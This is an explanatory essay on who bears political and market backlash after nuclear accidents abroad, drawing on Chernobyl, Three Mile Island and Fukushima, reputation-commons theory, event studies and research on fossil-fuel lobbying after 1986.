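# Who bears the political backlash when a technology fails somewhere else

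## How a failure in one place becomes a political problem in another

On March 15, 2011, the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, ordered seven of her country's 17 nuclear reactors off the grid. She was responding to the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which had lost its power supply in an earthquake and tsunami four days earlier. According to *Off the grid* (2011), a report by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, the order applied to plants that had started up before the end of 1980. It was to last three months, while all the country's reactors went through new safety tests.

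Germany and Switzerland went on to give up nuclear power by law, but Britain kept its plans for new reactors after the same news. In a press notice of March 17, the energy secretary, Chris Huhne, said, "We should not rush to judgment" (Huhne, 2011), and he asked the chief nuclear inspector, Mike Weightman, for a report. Within months the government confirmed all eight sites for new reactors listed in an earlier draft plan, as The Independent reported in *Government names eight new sites for nuclear power plants*. In October, Huhne (2011) reported in *The Rt Hon Chris Huhne MP's Written Ministerial Statement* that Weightman saw no reason to curtail existing plants or to change the siting of new ones.

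Economists and political scientists disagree about whether the backlash falls on everyone in the field, on whoever is politically exposed at home, or on the firm that failed. The answer affects safety because a firm that expects others to bear most of the backlash from its failures has less reason to spend money preventing them, whether it builds AI systems or runs reactors.

### Backlash and who pays for it

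Backlash is the hostile reaction to a technology after a failure, and it happens in public opinion, law and markets. DW reported polls in which up to 80 percent of Germans opposed Merkel's earlier decision to keep the reactors running longer, and about 110,000 people demonstrated in 450 towns on the day before her announcement. Legal backlash includes new rules, plant closures and lawsuits. In markets, customers stop buying and investors sell. These reactions need not happen together. Voters may be angry for a season without any law changing, and a regulator may tighten its rules years later, when most people have stopped paying attention. Investors can sell within the hour, based on a guess about what voters and regulators will do next year.

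The firm or state whose technology failed may face fines, lawsuits, lost customers or the loss of its license. Other firms in the same business may suffer too. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its requirements for every US plant owner. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* lists changes to fire protection, piping, operator training and emergency drills, as well as having at least two government inspectors live near each plant.

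Industries abroad also bear the backlash. Enerdata's *Germany shut down 7 pre-1980 nuclear reactors* reports that the utilities E.ON, EnBW and RWE announced shutdowns immediately after the German decision. The public can also face higher electricity bills, higher taxes if the state compensates plant owners, and dirtier air if coal plants replace the reactors. Germany's economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, conceded in March 2011 that the shutdown could raise electricity prices.

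The political backlash comes on top of the damage that the accident itself does. Belarus spent 22 percent of its national budget in 1991 on the consequences of the Chernobyl accident, although the plant stood in neighboring Ukraine, according to *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024). Belarus would have had to spend that money to deal with the fallout on its soil even if nobody had changed their mind about nuclear power.

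Three more terms describe how the loss from a backlash is divided. Spillover is the harm that one actor's failure does to others in the same field who did not fail, such as the output E.ON lost because of the Fukushima accident. Rival gain is the benefit competitors get when customers, investors or governments turn to them from the failed actor, as when a driver hears about a recall and buys another make of car. Blame share is the fraction of the total loss that falls on the actor whose technology failed.

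In an invented example, a backlash costs the plant's owner $2 billion, other nuclear firms $5 billion and electricity customers $3 billion. The blame share, which is the owner's share of the $10 billion total, is 20 percent, and the spillover onto the field is $5 billion. Competitors' gains should be recorded separately from losses. If the owner lost $2 billion and its competitors gained $1 billion, subtracting the gain would leave a net loss of $1 billion and an absurd blame share of 200 percent.

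### The three reactor accidents

Much of the evidence on backlash across borders comes from three accidents at nuclear power plants. Their severity is usually rated on a seven-level scale from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each level is about ten times more severe than the one below it, according to the IAEA leaflet *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*. The agency has applied the scale only since 1990, so the ratings for the 1979 and 1986 accidents are retrospective.

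The Three Mile Island nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, had two pressurized water reactors, which keep the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling in the core. Early on March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to the newer reactor's steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open, while control room instruments indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped as steam. The operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

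The Three Mile Island accident rates a 5 on the International Nuclear Event Scale because of the damage inside the plant. Very little radiation got out. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people nearby received an average of 1 millirem above the natural background, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. The industry's own summary, the World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident*, reports that local residents received no dose above background.

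Chernobyl was far worse, and is rated 7, the maximum on the International Nuclear Event Scale. On April 26, 1986, its fourth reactor went out of control during a test at low power, then exploded and burned. It was an RBMK, a Soviet design that uses graphite to sustain the nuclear reaction and water to cool it. According to the IAEA's *Frequently Asked Chernobyl Questions*, RBMK reactors had no containment, the concrete and steel dome that holds radiation in when a core fails. The explosion killed two workers, and 28 firemen and cleanup workers died of radiation sickness within three months.

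The Chernobyl release lasted about ten days. Most of the material fell near the plant, according to the World Health Organization's *Radiation* (2011), while winds carried the lighter part over Belarus, Russia, Ukraine and some of the rest of Europe. Makarin and colleagues note that rain then brought it down in patches on the Alps, the Welsh mountains, the Scottish Highlands, Sweden and Norway. Stations in Canada, Japan and the United States also detected it, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (1995) found that only the Southern Hemisphere was free of it. Soviet news acknowledged the accident on April 28, after Swedish air monitors had detected the radiation.

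Fukushima Daiichi had six boiling water reactors, in which the cooling water turns to steam in the core, and these did have containments. The earthquake and tsunami of March 11, 2011 killed more than 20,000 people. They also cut off the plant's electricity, both from outside and from its own generators. Three of the six reactors suffered severe core damage (UN Information Service, 2021).

UNSCEAR (2020), the UN's scientific committee on radiation, estimates that the Fukushima Daiichi plant released about 10 percent as much radioactive iodine-131 and 20 percent as much caesium-137 as Chernobyl. Around 80 percent of the airborne release drifted over the Pacific. The committee's chair, Gillian Hirth, said in 2021 that researchers had documented no harm to residents' health that they could attribute directly to the radiation.

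Fukushima still has the same rating as Chernobyl, 7, because the scale goes no higher and both plants released far more than the minimum for a 7. Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *International Nuclear Event Scale (INES)* dates Fukushima's rating, which was provisional at first, to April 12, 2011. Merkel had acted four weeks earlier, so her government was not responding to the rating. It was hardly responding to radiation either. Fallout from Chernobyl had contaminated fish in parts of Germany in 1986, but for practical purposes only the news of Fukushima reached the country in 2011.

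### Why cause is hard to establish

Disasters of this size are rare, and Makarin and colleagues count three reactor meltdowns in history. One could argue for a few more, since the IAEA's leaflet also lists a French reactor where one channel of fuel melted in 1980 with no release outside the site, but any reasonable count is too small for much statistical analysis. The three big accidents also differ in nearly everything that might matter, including the reactor's design, the amount of radioactive material released, the government's openness and the state of the energy market. A country that reacted to Chernobyl after ignoring Three Mile Island could have been reacting to any of these differences.

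An accident's effect on politics elsewhere is hard to isolate because other things change in the same years. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Impacts of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2017) tries to separate the accident's effect on national policy from electricity prices, the difficulty of financing reactors, and competition from gas, coal and renewables. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) treats the 1986 accident as only one of several causes of the industry's troubles. Other events can also push countries toward nuclear power. In April 2026, GZERO Media (2026) reported that dozens of countries were turning to it because the conflict between the United States and Iran had closed a waterway that once carried a fifth of the world's oil and gas. A survey of attitudes to reactors that spring would have reflected the oil shock as well as any remaining effect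 of Fukushima.

A policy that follows an accident isn't necessarily caused by it, which is a particular concern with Germany's response to Fukushima. *Germany shuts aging reactors in the wake of Japan's earthquake* (Physics Today, 2011) reports that anti-nuclear feeling was already strong and that organizers had planned the 50,000-strong human chain around Stuttgart before the earthquake. Five state elections were due within ten weeks, and the opposition called Merkel's moratorium a campaign maneuver. DW also mentions an eighth reactor, Krümmel, which would probably never restart. Breakdowns had already put it out of service, so counting it among the "reactors closed after Fukushima" attributes an earlier shutdown to the disaster.

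People can also underestimate the effect of an accident abroad, because delays cost money even when no plant closes. In Britain, which can look unaffected, regulators lengthened their assessment of new reactor designs to take the findings from Japan into account, according to Huhne's October statement.

### Two ways of measuring a backlash

The simplest way to estimate an accident's effect on nuclear expansion is to compare the average number of reactors a country added each year before and after it. But this method can attribute to the accident a decline that had already begun. Suppose a country added four reactors a year around 1970, three around 1978, two around 1985, and one a year after Chernobyl. The averages would show a large drop, but most of it could have been predicted from the earlier slowdown.

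Makarin and colleagues use a more careful version for 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. In slightly simplified notation, they estimate

growth(i, t) = β × after(t) + Γ × X(i, t) + γ(i) + ε(i, t)

Here growth(i, t) is the change in the number of operating reactors in country i in year t, and after(t) is 0 before Chernobyl and 1 afterward. The term γ(i) gives each country its own baseline, so France after the accident is compared with France before it rather than with Brazil. X(i, t) adjusts for the country's income in some versions and, in others, for its own long-run trend, which accounts for the slowdown in the example above. ε(i, t) is whatever remains unexplained. The number of interest is β, the average shift in yearly growth after the accident.

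Even so, β includes the effects of anything else that changed everywhere at about the same time. If fuel became cheaper worldwide in 1986, β would combine some of that effect with Chernobyl's.

Comparing places that an accident affected to different degrees helps separate its effects from those of national politics and news. Chernobyl's fallout landed unevenly on Sweden, depending largely on where it rained. *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents* (Mehic, 2023) compares the caesium in each municipality's soil with its election results, adjusting for residents' earlier views on nuclear power. All Swedes had the same national government and broadly the same national news, so neither can explain a gap between high-fallout and low-fallout areas. But the method captures only the effect of extra fallout. It misses any effect the news had on everyone at once, which is the entire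 effect in a country with almost no fallout, like Germany after Fukushima in 2011.

For markets the standard tool is the event study, which measures how far share prices moved beyond what the market would predict around a piece of news. The researcher fixes the day of the news and then uses an earlier stretch of trading, the estimation window, to learn how the firm's shares normally move with the market. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame suggest 120 days. The result is a line with two numbers, a (the share's usual drift) and b (how strongly it follows the market). Around the news comes the event window, which for short-run effects might run from ten trading days before to ten after. For each day in it,

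abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

and the researcher adds up the daily figures. The two windows must not overlap, as EventStudyTools' *Introduction to event studies* explains, because the shock would then leak into the estimate of what is normal.

Suppose a utility has a = 0 and b = 0.8, and the market falls 3 percent on the day of an accident at one of its plants. Its shares would be expected to fall 2.4 percent. If they fall 7 percent, the abnormal return is −4.6 percent, and if the company was worth $10 billion, its owners have lost $460 million because of the accident.

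The same calculation for competitors shows whether they had a spillover (negative abnormal returns) or a rival gain (positive ones). If competitors worth $40 billion together fell an abnormal 1 percent, they lost $400 million, and the failed firm's blame share, counting shareholders only, is 460/860, or about 53 percent. A small percentage fall across competitors can be nearly as large in dollars as the failed firm's own loss.

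The textbook chapter *Event Studies* sets out when such a result shows cause. The news must surprise investors, no other news may fall inside the window, and the model of normal returns must be right. The second condition is hard to meet for Fukushima. The earthquake that disabled the reactors also wrecked a stretch of Japan's coast, so a Japanese utility's share price that week reflects both the nuclear accident and the wider damage. For German utilities, Merkel's order came only four days after the tsunami. A window of ten trading days on either side includes both events, so it can't be used to separate investors' fear of nuclear power in general from their reaction to the decision in Berlin. EventStudyTools advises short windows for this reason, but a short window captures only investors' first guess about rules that legislatures may take years to write.

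An event study also requires a company with traded stock. The Soviet state owned Chernobyl, the site of the worst of the three accidents, so there is no stock price from which to estimate a blame share.

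## Three views of who pays

The three views of who bears a backlash differ on what happens after a failure. On the shared-blame view, outsiders can't tell the members of a field apart, so they blame all of them when one fails. On the home-politics view, each country's own parties, protest movements and elections determine whether a foreign failure has consequences there, and for whom. On the own-fault view, customers, courts and investors know which actor failed. They punish that actor and spare its rivals, which may even gain its business.

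Most researchers who hold one of these views allow exceptions to it, and the main theory behind shared blame includes the condition under which the own-fault view would be right.

### Shared blame

A collective reputation attaches to a group because outsiders cannot tell its members apart. Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, formally modeled how such a reputation forms and why it can last. Later writers on industries' reputations start from his 1996 version.

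His examples are corrupt officials and careless factory workers, but the logic applies to any group whose members' records outsiders only partly know. Outsiders fill the gaps in what they know about one member with what they know about the others. They would ignore the group if they knew every member's record, and no member would gain by behaving well if outsiders knew nobody's record.

In the model, some agents never cheat, some always do, and the rest, the opportunists, cheat when it pays. In every period each agent meets a new customer, who can offer a valuable job or a lesser one in which cheating does less harm. The customer may discover that the agent has cheated before, or may miss it. In the simplest version the chance of discovery is x, however often the agent has cheated, and an opportunist whom customers trust stays honest if

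G < x × δ × (B − b)

G is the gain from cheating in one period, and B and b are what the agent earns from the valuable and the lesser job. The factor δ, between 0 and 1, discounts the next period. It is smaller if the agent is impatient or likely to leave the field soon. The right-hand side is what the agent expects to lose in later earnings by cheating. If customers distrust the whole group, they offer everyone in it the lesser job. A clean record then doesn't raise the agent's earnings, so the right-hand side is zero and the agent always gains by cheating.

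Suppose a field has 100 suppliers, of which 20 never cheat, 20 always cheat and 60 are opportunists. Every year a tenth of them leave, and newcomers in the same proportions replace them. Customers discover half of the suppliers that have cheated, and they give a supplier valuable work only if it is at least two-thirds likely not to cheat. Valuable work earns 10 more a year than lesser work, cheating brings in 3, and δ is 0.81.

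If the opportunists are honest, 80 suppliers are honest and have clean records, and 11 of the 20 cheats also look clean because they are new or nobody has caught them. A clean-looking supplier is honest with probability 80/91, or 88 percent, so customers trust it. Cheating would cost an opportunist about 4 a year and bring in 3, so it stays honest. If the opportunists cheat, only 20 suppliers are honest, and 44 cheats also look clean. The probability that a clean-looking supplier is honest falls to 20/64, about 31 percent, and customers trust nobody. Either situation can persist with the same suppliers and the same quality of information.

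In the model, a bad reputation can also outlast the people who earned it. Suppose cheating becomes so profitable for one year that every opportunist cheats, and then conditions return to normal. Those opportunists have already damaged their records, so they keep cheating. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but customers can't tell how long a supplier has been in business. Even if every newcomer behaved, a supplier with a clean-looking record would not reach a two-thirds chance of being honest until the seventh year.

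A newcomer in the first year therefore expects six years of lesser work whatever it does. It gains about 11 in present value by cheating through those years and can lose at most about 7 afterward. So it cheats, next year's newcomers face the same calculation, and the field never recovers. Tirole calls this the "original sin of their elders." A crackdown that lasts a single period may not help, because newcomers still expect distrust once it ends.

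This model doesn't fit accidents exactly. The group in the model loses its good name because most of its members misbehaved, whereas a meltdown at one reactor changes only what outsiders believe about the other operators, whose conduct is the same as before. The model is still relevant to what happens afterward, because a careful operator gains less from being careful if regulators and voters will treat it as dangerous anyway.

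In 2002 the management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett argued that firms in an industry share a "reputation commons," like a common pasture that every herder has reason to overgraze. Barnett and King (2008) explain in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that such a commons exists when one firm's actions influence how observers judge another firm or the industry as a whole. A firm that saves money on safety keeps the saving, but its competitors bear part of the damage to the common reputation.

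Outsiders lump firms together for several reasons. Competitors use similar equipment and methods, so a fault in one suggests a fault in the others. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, add that finding out which firms are safe can be more trouble than it is worth to outsiders. People also remember extreme cases and overestimate how typical they are. After BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, one survey firm's index of the energy industry's reputation fell by 25 percent, although the accident was BP's alone. Governments sometimes group firms together too. Barnett and King note that US officials charged all chemical producers a fee for cleaning up toxic waste dumps because they couldn't establish which companies had contributed to them.

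The damage one failure does to a group depends on how the members' behavior combines into a shared reputation. Tirole takes that reputation to reflect the average of the members' past behavior, and in a field of 50 equal firms one disgrace could lower the average by only 2 percent. *Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies* (2014), an article about European chlorine companies, argues that an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, meaning its level depends on the worst contributor. In that case, the same disgrace would bring down the reputation of all 50 firms.

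Barnett and King tested whether accidents at US chemical firms also lowered the value of other firms in the industry. They studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, and measured abnormal returns over the following five days for 735 firms with chemical operations. After an accident that injured an average number of workers, about 3.5, the firm responsible lost roughly 1.4 percent of its value. Other firms with a plant in the same narrow branch of the industry lost about 0.15 percent, and another 0.83 percent if a worker died.

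These spillovers grew after December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Barnett and King estimate that an average accident cost other firms in the same branch about 0.3 percent of their value before Bhopal and 1.1 percent in the five years after it. Bhopal did not make later accidents any worse, so investors must have changed their minds about what an accident at one firm meant for the others. The regressions explain only 1 to 2 percent of the variation in share prices, so the estimates are a poor guide to any single accident.

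How far blame spreads also depends on how well people think they understand a technology. Barnett and King cite the psychologists Paul Slovic and Elke Weber, who observed that a train wreck that kills many people can cause little alarm beyond the victims' families and friends, while a small mishap at a nuclear waste site may cause far more because people take it as a warning of something worse.

That would make nuclear power an extreme case of shared blame, and people in the business have described it that way. After Three Mile Island, the founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US industry's safety body, said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." In 2009, two years before Fukushima, the economists Paul Joskow and John Parsons warned that one more serious accident in any country could badly damage "any hope of a nuclear renaissance," the revival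 of reactor building that many people then expected (quoted in Csereklyei 2013, *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*).

A nuclear accident can hurt the industry in other countries even if public fear closes no plants there. Governments everywhere can respond by reviewing their own reactors and asking for new equipment, which raises costs and lengthens construction. Lenders also worry about the next accident, so they charge higher interest on money that a builder must borrow years before selling any electricity. Some planned reactors then stop being worth building, even in countries whose voters never turned against them.

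### Home politics

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, visible disaster that puts an issue on the political agenda. Thomas Birkland developed the idea in *After Disaster* (1997). His definition also requires that the event be fairly rare, that it do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that the public learn of it at about the same time as policymakers. Officials and industries therefore lose their usual head start in defining the problem. Groups that had been losing the argument gain a vivid example and a larger audience. But the disaster only creates an opening, which an organized group has to use.

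Another theory, the advocacy coalition framework of Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith, treats policy as a contest between coalitions whose core beliefs rarely change. An outside shock can shift money, votes or attention from one coalition to another. The Swedish political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt thought this left out self-interest. According to Csereklyei, he argued that a shock is more likely to change policy when those in power see it as a threat to their basic interests or a chance to advance them.

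Nohrstedt's example was Sweden. After Three Mile Island, the Swedish government called a referendum on nuclear power, which led to a phase-out with a 2010 deadline. A phase-out is a legal decision to stop using a technology by closing existing plants or not replacing them. Seven years after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl dropped fallout on Sweden and public pressure was immense, but the government did not speed up the phase-out. Nohrstedt concluded that short-term political interests drove the decision to hold a referendum, but that there would have been no referendum without Three Mile Island.

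The best-known comparison across countries is Koopmans and Duyvendak's *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (1995). They wanted to know whether people protest because something bad has happened to them or because they have a chance of changing it. Chernobyl let them test this because it gave several countries much the same problem on the same day. They counted the anti-nuclear protests reported in one national newspaper in each of four countries from 1975 to 1989.

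Protest rose steeply in West Germany, in both the number of events and participants. It rose less in Switzerland, mainly through a few mass demonstrations. France had slightly more protests but no significant increase in participants, and the Netherlands had no detectable change. Germans in Saarbrücken marched against the French nuclear plant at Cattenom, while nobody in France challenged it. Officials also responded differently. In Kehl, Germany, children had to stay off the grass and people did not eat the lettuces, while French authorities across the Rhine in Strasbourg declared very similar lettuces harmless.

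Koopmans and Duyvendak explain the German reaction by what was already happening there. Less than a month before Chernobyl, a campaign against a nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf, in Bavaria, had drawn 80,000 people to a demonstration. The movement had organizers, an audience and a building site to oppose. The Social Democrats, the main opposition party, had come out against the plant in 1984, and after the accident they called for giving up nuclear power within ten years. The federal government remained firmly in favor, so protesters still had a plant to stop, and they had powerful allies who might help them.

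The French anti-nuclear movement had dwindled after the Socialists took office in 1981, and every major party in the country still supported nuclear power. According to Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, protest in France had once been as widespread and intense as elsewhere, but courts, parties and local governments gave protesters no way to reach policymakers.

One objection to Koopmans and Duyvendak is that Germany and Switzerland received higher average doses of radiation than France and the Netherlands, so the countries rank in roughly the same order by protest as by exposure. They answer that nobody could have known these averages in the first weeks. Contamination varied enormously from place to place, and readings in parts of France reached up to 400 times the normal level. They also point to Brokdorf, in a lightly affected part of northern Germany, where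 a nuclear plant became the target of mass demonstrations. Their reply is good on what protesters knew but weaker on what governments and newspapers told them, since official warnings may have followed the readings.

The Dutch case shows why counting protests can mislead. The Netherlands was choosing sites for two new nuclear plants when Chernobyl exploded, and national elections were close. The right-wing government quickly postponed the decision and ordered new studies of whether the plants were safe and necessary. Only a few dozen people came to the rallies that followed, so a count of protests would miss the delay the accident caused. The timing of an election decided this case too, so it still fits the home-politics view, but the legal backlash happened without a mass movement.

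In the undergraduate thesis *Abrupt Changes in Nuclear Power Development*, Mattsson (2014) reaches a similar conclusion from six countries followed over decades. Accidents led to lasting reversals mainly where national parties had come to disagree over nuclear power. Mattsson also finds that a government's dependence on imported energy and the centralization of the state affect whether nuclear plans survive.

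Bratt (2012), in *The Global Political Aftershocks of the Fukushima-Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, applies the view to 2011, arguing that Fukushima accentuated political and economic conditions that already existed. He was answering predictions like that of the policy scholar Trevor Findlay, who had written that "a major nuclear accident anywhere is a major accident everywhere." Of 35 countries with reactors running, under construction or under contract, Bratt counts five that chose a phase-out and 30 that kept or expanded their programs.

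Bratt concludes that public opinion and the strength of the anti-nuclear coalition separate the countries that phased out nuclear power from those that kept it, with Germany's coalition the strongest in the world. The size of the nuclear industry does not separate the two groups, and democracy is a poor predictor, since more free countries kept nuclear power than dropped it. Nor does dependence on nuclear electricity explain why some countries kept it, because the phase-out countries drew a larger share of their power from reactors (26 percent on average, against 20).

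The evidence on opinion is weaker than it looks. Average support for nuclear power was 30 percent in the phase-out countries and 39 percent in the others, but the poll dates from late May 2011, more than two months after the Fukushima accident. By then the accident had influenced opinion, so the poll can't measure earlier support. Individual countries don't fit the averages well either. Support was higher in Japan (41 percent), which Bratt counts among the phase-out countries, than in France (34 percent), which kept its reactors.

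Two of Bratt's own findings also help the rival views. The country whose politics changed most was Japan, where the accident happened, as the own-fault view would lead one to expect. And countries that kept their reactors still faced new costs. Canadian operators, for example, installed devices to prevent hydrogen explosions and bought more backup generators and pumps. Bratt thinks cheap natural gas and scarce financing did the industry more harm, but these costs are still a spillover from the accident.

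### Own fault

The own-fault view holds that the firm responsible for an accident bears the backlash. If investigators trace the accident to one firm's design, maintenance or management, people have little reason to change their minds about other firms. Customers who still want the product buy it from another firm. Courts order the firm that caused the harm to compensate the victims, since its competitors did them no wrong. Investors mark down the failed firm because they expect fines and lost sales, and may mark up its rivals because they expect those firms to gain sales. Car recalls are the usual test case, because a driver who loses faith in one make can easily switch to another.

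This is consistent with Tirole's model, in which collective reputation plays no role when outsiders observe each member's behavior perfectly. Yue and Ingram likewise write that the commons problem disappears if a firm can set itself apart from its industry, but they doubt that many firms can. Nike and Starbucks faced boycotts over working conditions that were better than their competitors'. Activists may even prefer such targets, because a firm that cares about its standards is more likely to give in.

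Rivals can gain only if people still want the product. Yue and Ingram describe a study of American brewing that found both effects. When one state prohibited alcohol, breweries multiplied in neighboring states, which could now supply its drinkers. When too many neighbors had prohibited it, the number of local breweries fell because the trade began to look illegitimate. The nuclear industry is in a worse position than brewers or car makers because households buy electricity, and a country that loses faith in one nuclear plant can replace it with gas or coal rather than a better nuclear plant.

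After Chernobyl, Western reactor builders argued that the accident was a failure of Soviet design. In Chernobyl's RBMK reactors, the cooling water absorbs some of the neutrons that drive the chain reaction. When the water boils away, fewer neutrons are lost and the power can rise, which boils more water. Most Western reactors use water instead of graphite to sustain the chain reaction, so losing water slows it down. Western plants also had containments, and the builders could cite the small release at Three Mile Island as proof that their approach worked. By this reasoning, Western voters had learned nothing from Chernobyl about the safety of their local plants.

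The engineering argument that Western reactors could not fail the way Chernobyl had was sound, but it could not rule out other serious failures. The people making it also had an interest in distancing themselves from the Soviet Union. After Bhopal, Union Carbide had the opposite interest, and its chairman said, "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." A firm at fault benefits from spreading the blame, and its competitors benefit from confining it to that firm, so neither side's statements are good evidence of how widely outsiders spread it.

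Blaming Soviet design also creates a new group with a shared reputation. East Germany's power reactors were Soviet designs but, unlike Chernobyl's, used pressurized water and no graphite. Bratt reports that Germany shut them down over safety concerns after unification in 1990, while the western plants kept running. The condition of the plants may have fully justified those concerns. But "Soviet" is a much wider category than the type of reactor that exploded, so it includes more actors who had no part in the failure.

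Defenders of the nuclear industry could not blame the Fukushima accident on Soviet design, because the reactors were an American type with containments, in a rich democracy with long experience of nuclear power. They pointed instead to the plant's age. The earthquake and tsunami also heavily damaged Fukushima Daini, a plant seven miles to the south, but its reactors were about a decade newer and shut down without a meltdown. On March 22, 2011, the British environmental writer George Monbiot wrote that the accident had converted him to nuclear power. He argued that an enormous earthquake and tsunami had hit a badly designed old plant and, as far as anyone knew, nobody had received a lethal dose of radiation.

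Anti-nuclear campaigners took the same facts as proof that even an experienced industrial country could not run reactors safely. Merkel's first order after the accident was closer to Monbiot's distinction, because it closed only reactors from before the end of 1980, but the phase-out she announced that May also covered the newer ones.

### Where the views part

The views lead to different expectations on four disputed points.

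| Disputed point | If blame is shared | If home politics decides | If the culprit pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders tell members apart? | No. Careful firms lose about as much as careless ones. | It matters less than whether a party or movement can use the accident. | Yes, once investigators find the cause. Only actors with the same fault lose. |
| Does the accident cause the policy or license it? | It causes it, even in countries with no earlier dispute. | It licenses what somebody at home already wanted. | It changes policy only where the same fault exists. |
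| Does the reaction last? | Yes, possibly longer than the people at fault stay in the field. | As long as the coalition behind it holds together. | Rivals recover quickly. The culprit suffers until it repairs the fault or closes. |
| Does the culprit pay more than the rest? | More than any one rival, but only a small part of the total. | It varies by country. A foreign firm may pay more. | Yes, nearly everything, and rivals may gain. |

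Some outsiders are better than others at telling members apart. A safety inspector can distinguish two reactors that look identical to a voter, and an analyst who covers chemical companies knows which ones run old plants. The same accident could therefore produce own-fault results in the stock market and shared blame in parliament. Timing also matters, because nobody knows the cause in the first days. A fair test would compare innocent firms to see whether those that share the culprit's design or practices lose more than those that don't.

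Proposals made before an accident help show whether it caused a policy or only licensed one that people already wanted. Germany had legislated a nuclear phase-out under Merkel's predecessor, and she had reversed it only months before Fukushima, so her opponents already had a policy to propose in March 2011. But an accident that only licenses a policy can still be responsible for its cost. If Nohrstedt is right that Sweden would not have held its referendum without Three Mile Island, anything the vote cost Swedish utilities is a cost of that accident, even if Swedish politicians wanted the vote for their own reasons.

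A backlash may last for different lengths of time in public opinion and in law. Hofrichter and Reif (1990), in *Evolution of Environmental Attitudes in the European Community*, found that Chernobyl had a clear and persistent effect on attitudes to nuclear energy in every country they studied. That included countries whose governments changed nothing, which suggests that shared blame describes opinion better than policy. Their article appeared only four years after the accident, so it can't show whether the effect lasted a generation. Sweden's phase-out law did not last as intended, since parliament overturned it in 2010, the year of the original deadline.

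Whether the culprit pays more than the rest depends on whether losses are measured in proportion to firm size or in dollars. In the chemical accidents, the firm responsible lost about 1.4 percent of its value and each competitor in the same branch about 0.15 percent, so the culprit lost roughly nine times as much in proportion to its size. But if it was worth $10 billion and its competitors $300 billion together, it would have lost $140 million and they would have lost $450 million, for a blame share of 24 percent. An investor choosing between the firms would care about the proportional losses. A firm deciding how much to spend on preventing the accident would bear only the $140 million.

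## Whether Chernobyl stopped reactor building in the West

In 1985, 294 of the world's 363 operating reactors were in democracies, most of which have built few since. If Chernobyl is the reason, the Western nuclear industry suffered heavily for a failure it had no part in. Makarin and colleagues make the most detailed case that it is, in a preliminary draft from July 2024. They find a sharp break in reactor building in 1986, but American utilities had stopped ordering reactors eight years earlier.

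### The drop after 1986

Makarin and colleagues count a country as a democracy if it scored at least 8 out of 10 in 1985 on Polity IV, a standard rating of political systems. Fifteen of their 34 countries qualify. Of these, the United States (90), France (43) and Britain (38) had the most reactors. Makarin and colleagues estimate the shift in growth after Chernobyl separately for democracies and for the other countries.

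By the simplest estimate, the average democracy added about 0.7 fewer reactors a year after Chernobyl than before it. The drop is 1.0 if the estimate allows each country its own long-run trend, and 1.2 if it adjusts for income. In the other 19 countries, the drop ranges from zero to 0.3.

That gap fits the home-politics view, since voters and pressure groups can obstruct a reactor more easily in a democracy. But the comparison is rough. It uses countries' 1985 scores, so South Korea counts as undemocratic throughout, although it held free presidential elections from 1987 and kept building reactors. Countries that had few reactors in 1985 also had less growth to lose.

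Cost may also explain part of the gap. The draft compares recent Chinese reactors, which took four to six years to build and cost about $2 billion each, with two in the US state of Georgia whose estimated cost rose from $14 billion to $23 billion. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that other countries could learn from how China has contained its construction costs.

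### How coal, oil and gas interests used the accident

Makarin and colleagues think the drop in reactor building was concentrated in democracies because fossil-fuel interests used the fear of meltdowns against nuclear power. They look for evidence of this in the United States and Britain.

For the US Congress, they matched campaign donations from fossil-fuel companies between 1979 and 2014 with members' votes on nuclear bills, comparing each member's record at different times. Before Chernobyl, members missed more of these votes when they received more of this money and, oddly, cast fewer votes against nuclear power. Afterward, larger donations were associated with more anti-nuclear votes and fewer pro-nuclear ones, especially on bills that passed or failed narrowly. The researchers suggest that donations persuaded supporters of nuclear power to miss votes before the accident and to vote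 against nuclear power after it.

The companies' donations also rose about 40 percent relative to those of other firms in the 1986 election cycle and were about 49 percent higher over the following decade, although both estimates are imprecise. After Fukushima, they rose again, by about 145 percent.

The newspaper evidence covers the three largest dailies in each state for six months on either side of the accident, with articles sorted by ChatGPT according to their attitude to nuclear energy. Newspapers that had carried twice as much fossil-fuel advertising as others before Chernobyl increased their anti-nuclear articles by over 20 percent more afterward. Because the companies didn't buy more advertising after the accident, the study suggests that editors may have been protecting a regular source of income. But newspapers with many such advertisements may also have served coal or oil regions,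 where readers had their own reasons to dislike nuclear power.

In Britain, miners' unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament (MPs). The miners had lost a long strike the year before Chernobyl, and Margaret Thatcher's government saw nuclear energy as a way to depend on them less. After the accident, MPs sponsored by miners' unions gave about 0.13 more anti-nuclear speeches a month than other MPs, or one extra every eight months. The average was only 0.02 a month. MPs sponsored by other unions showed no such change, and the miners' MPs did not begin talking more about hospitals or clean water, so general concern for public safety is an unlikely explanation. The gap appeared only in 1987, with an election approaching.

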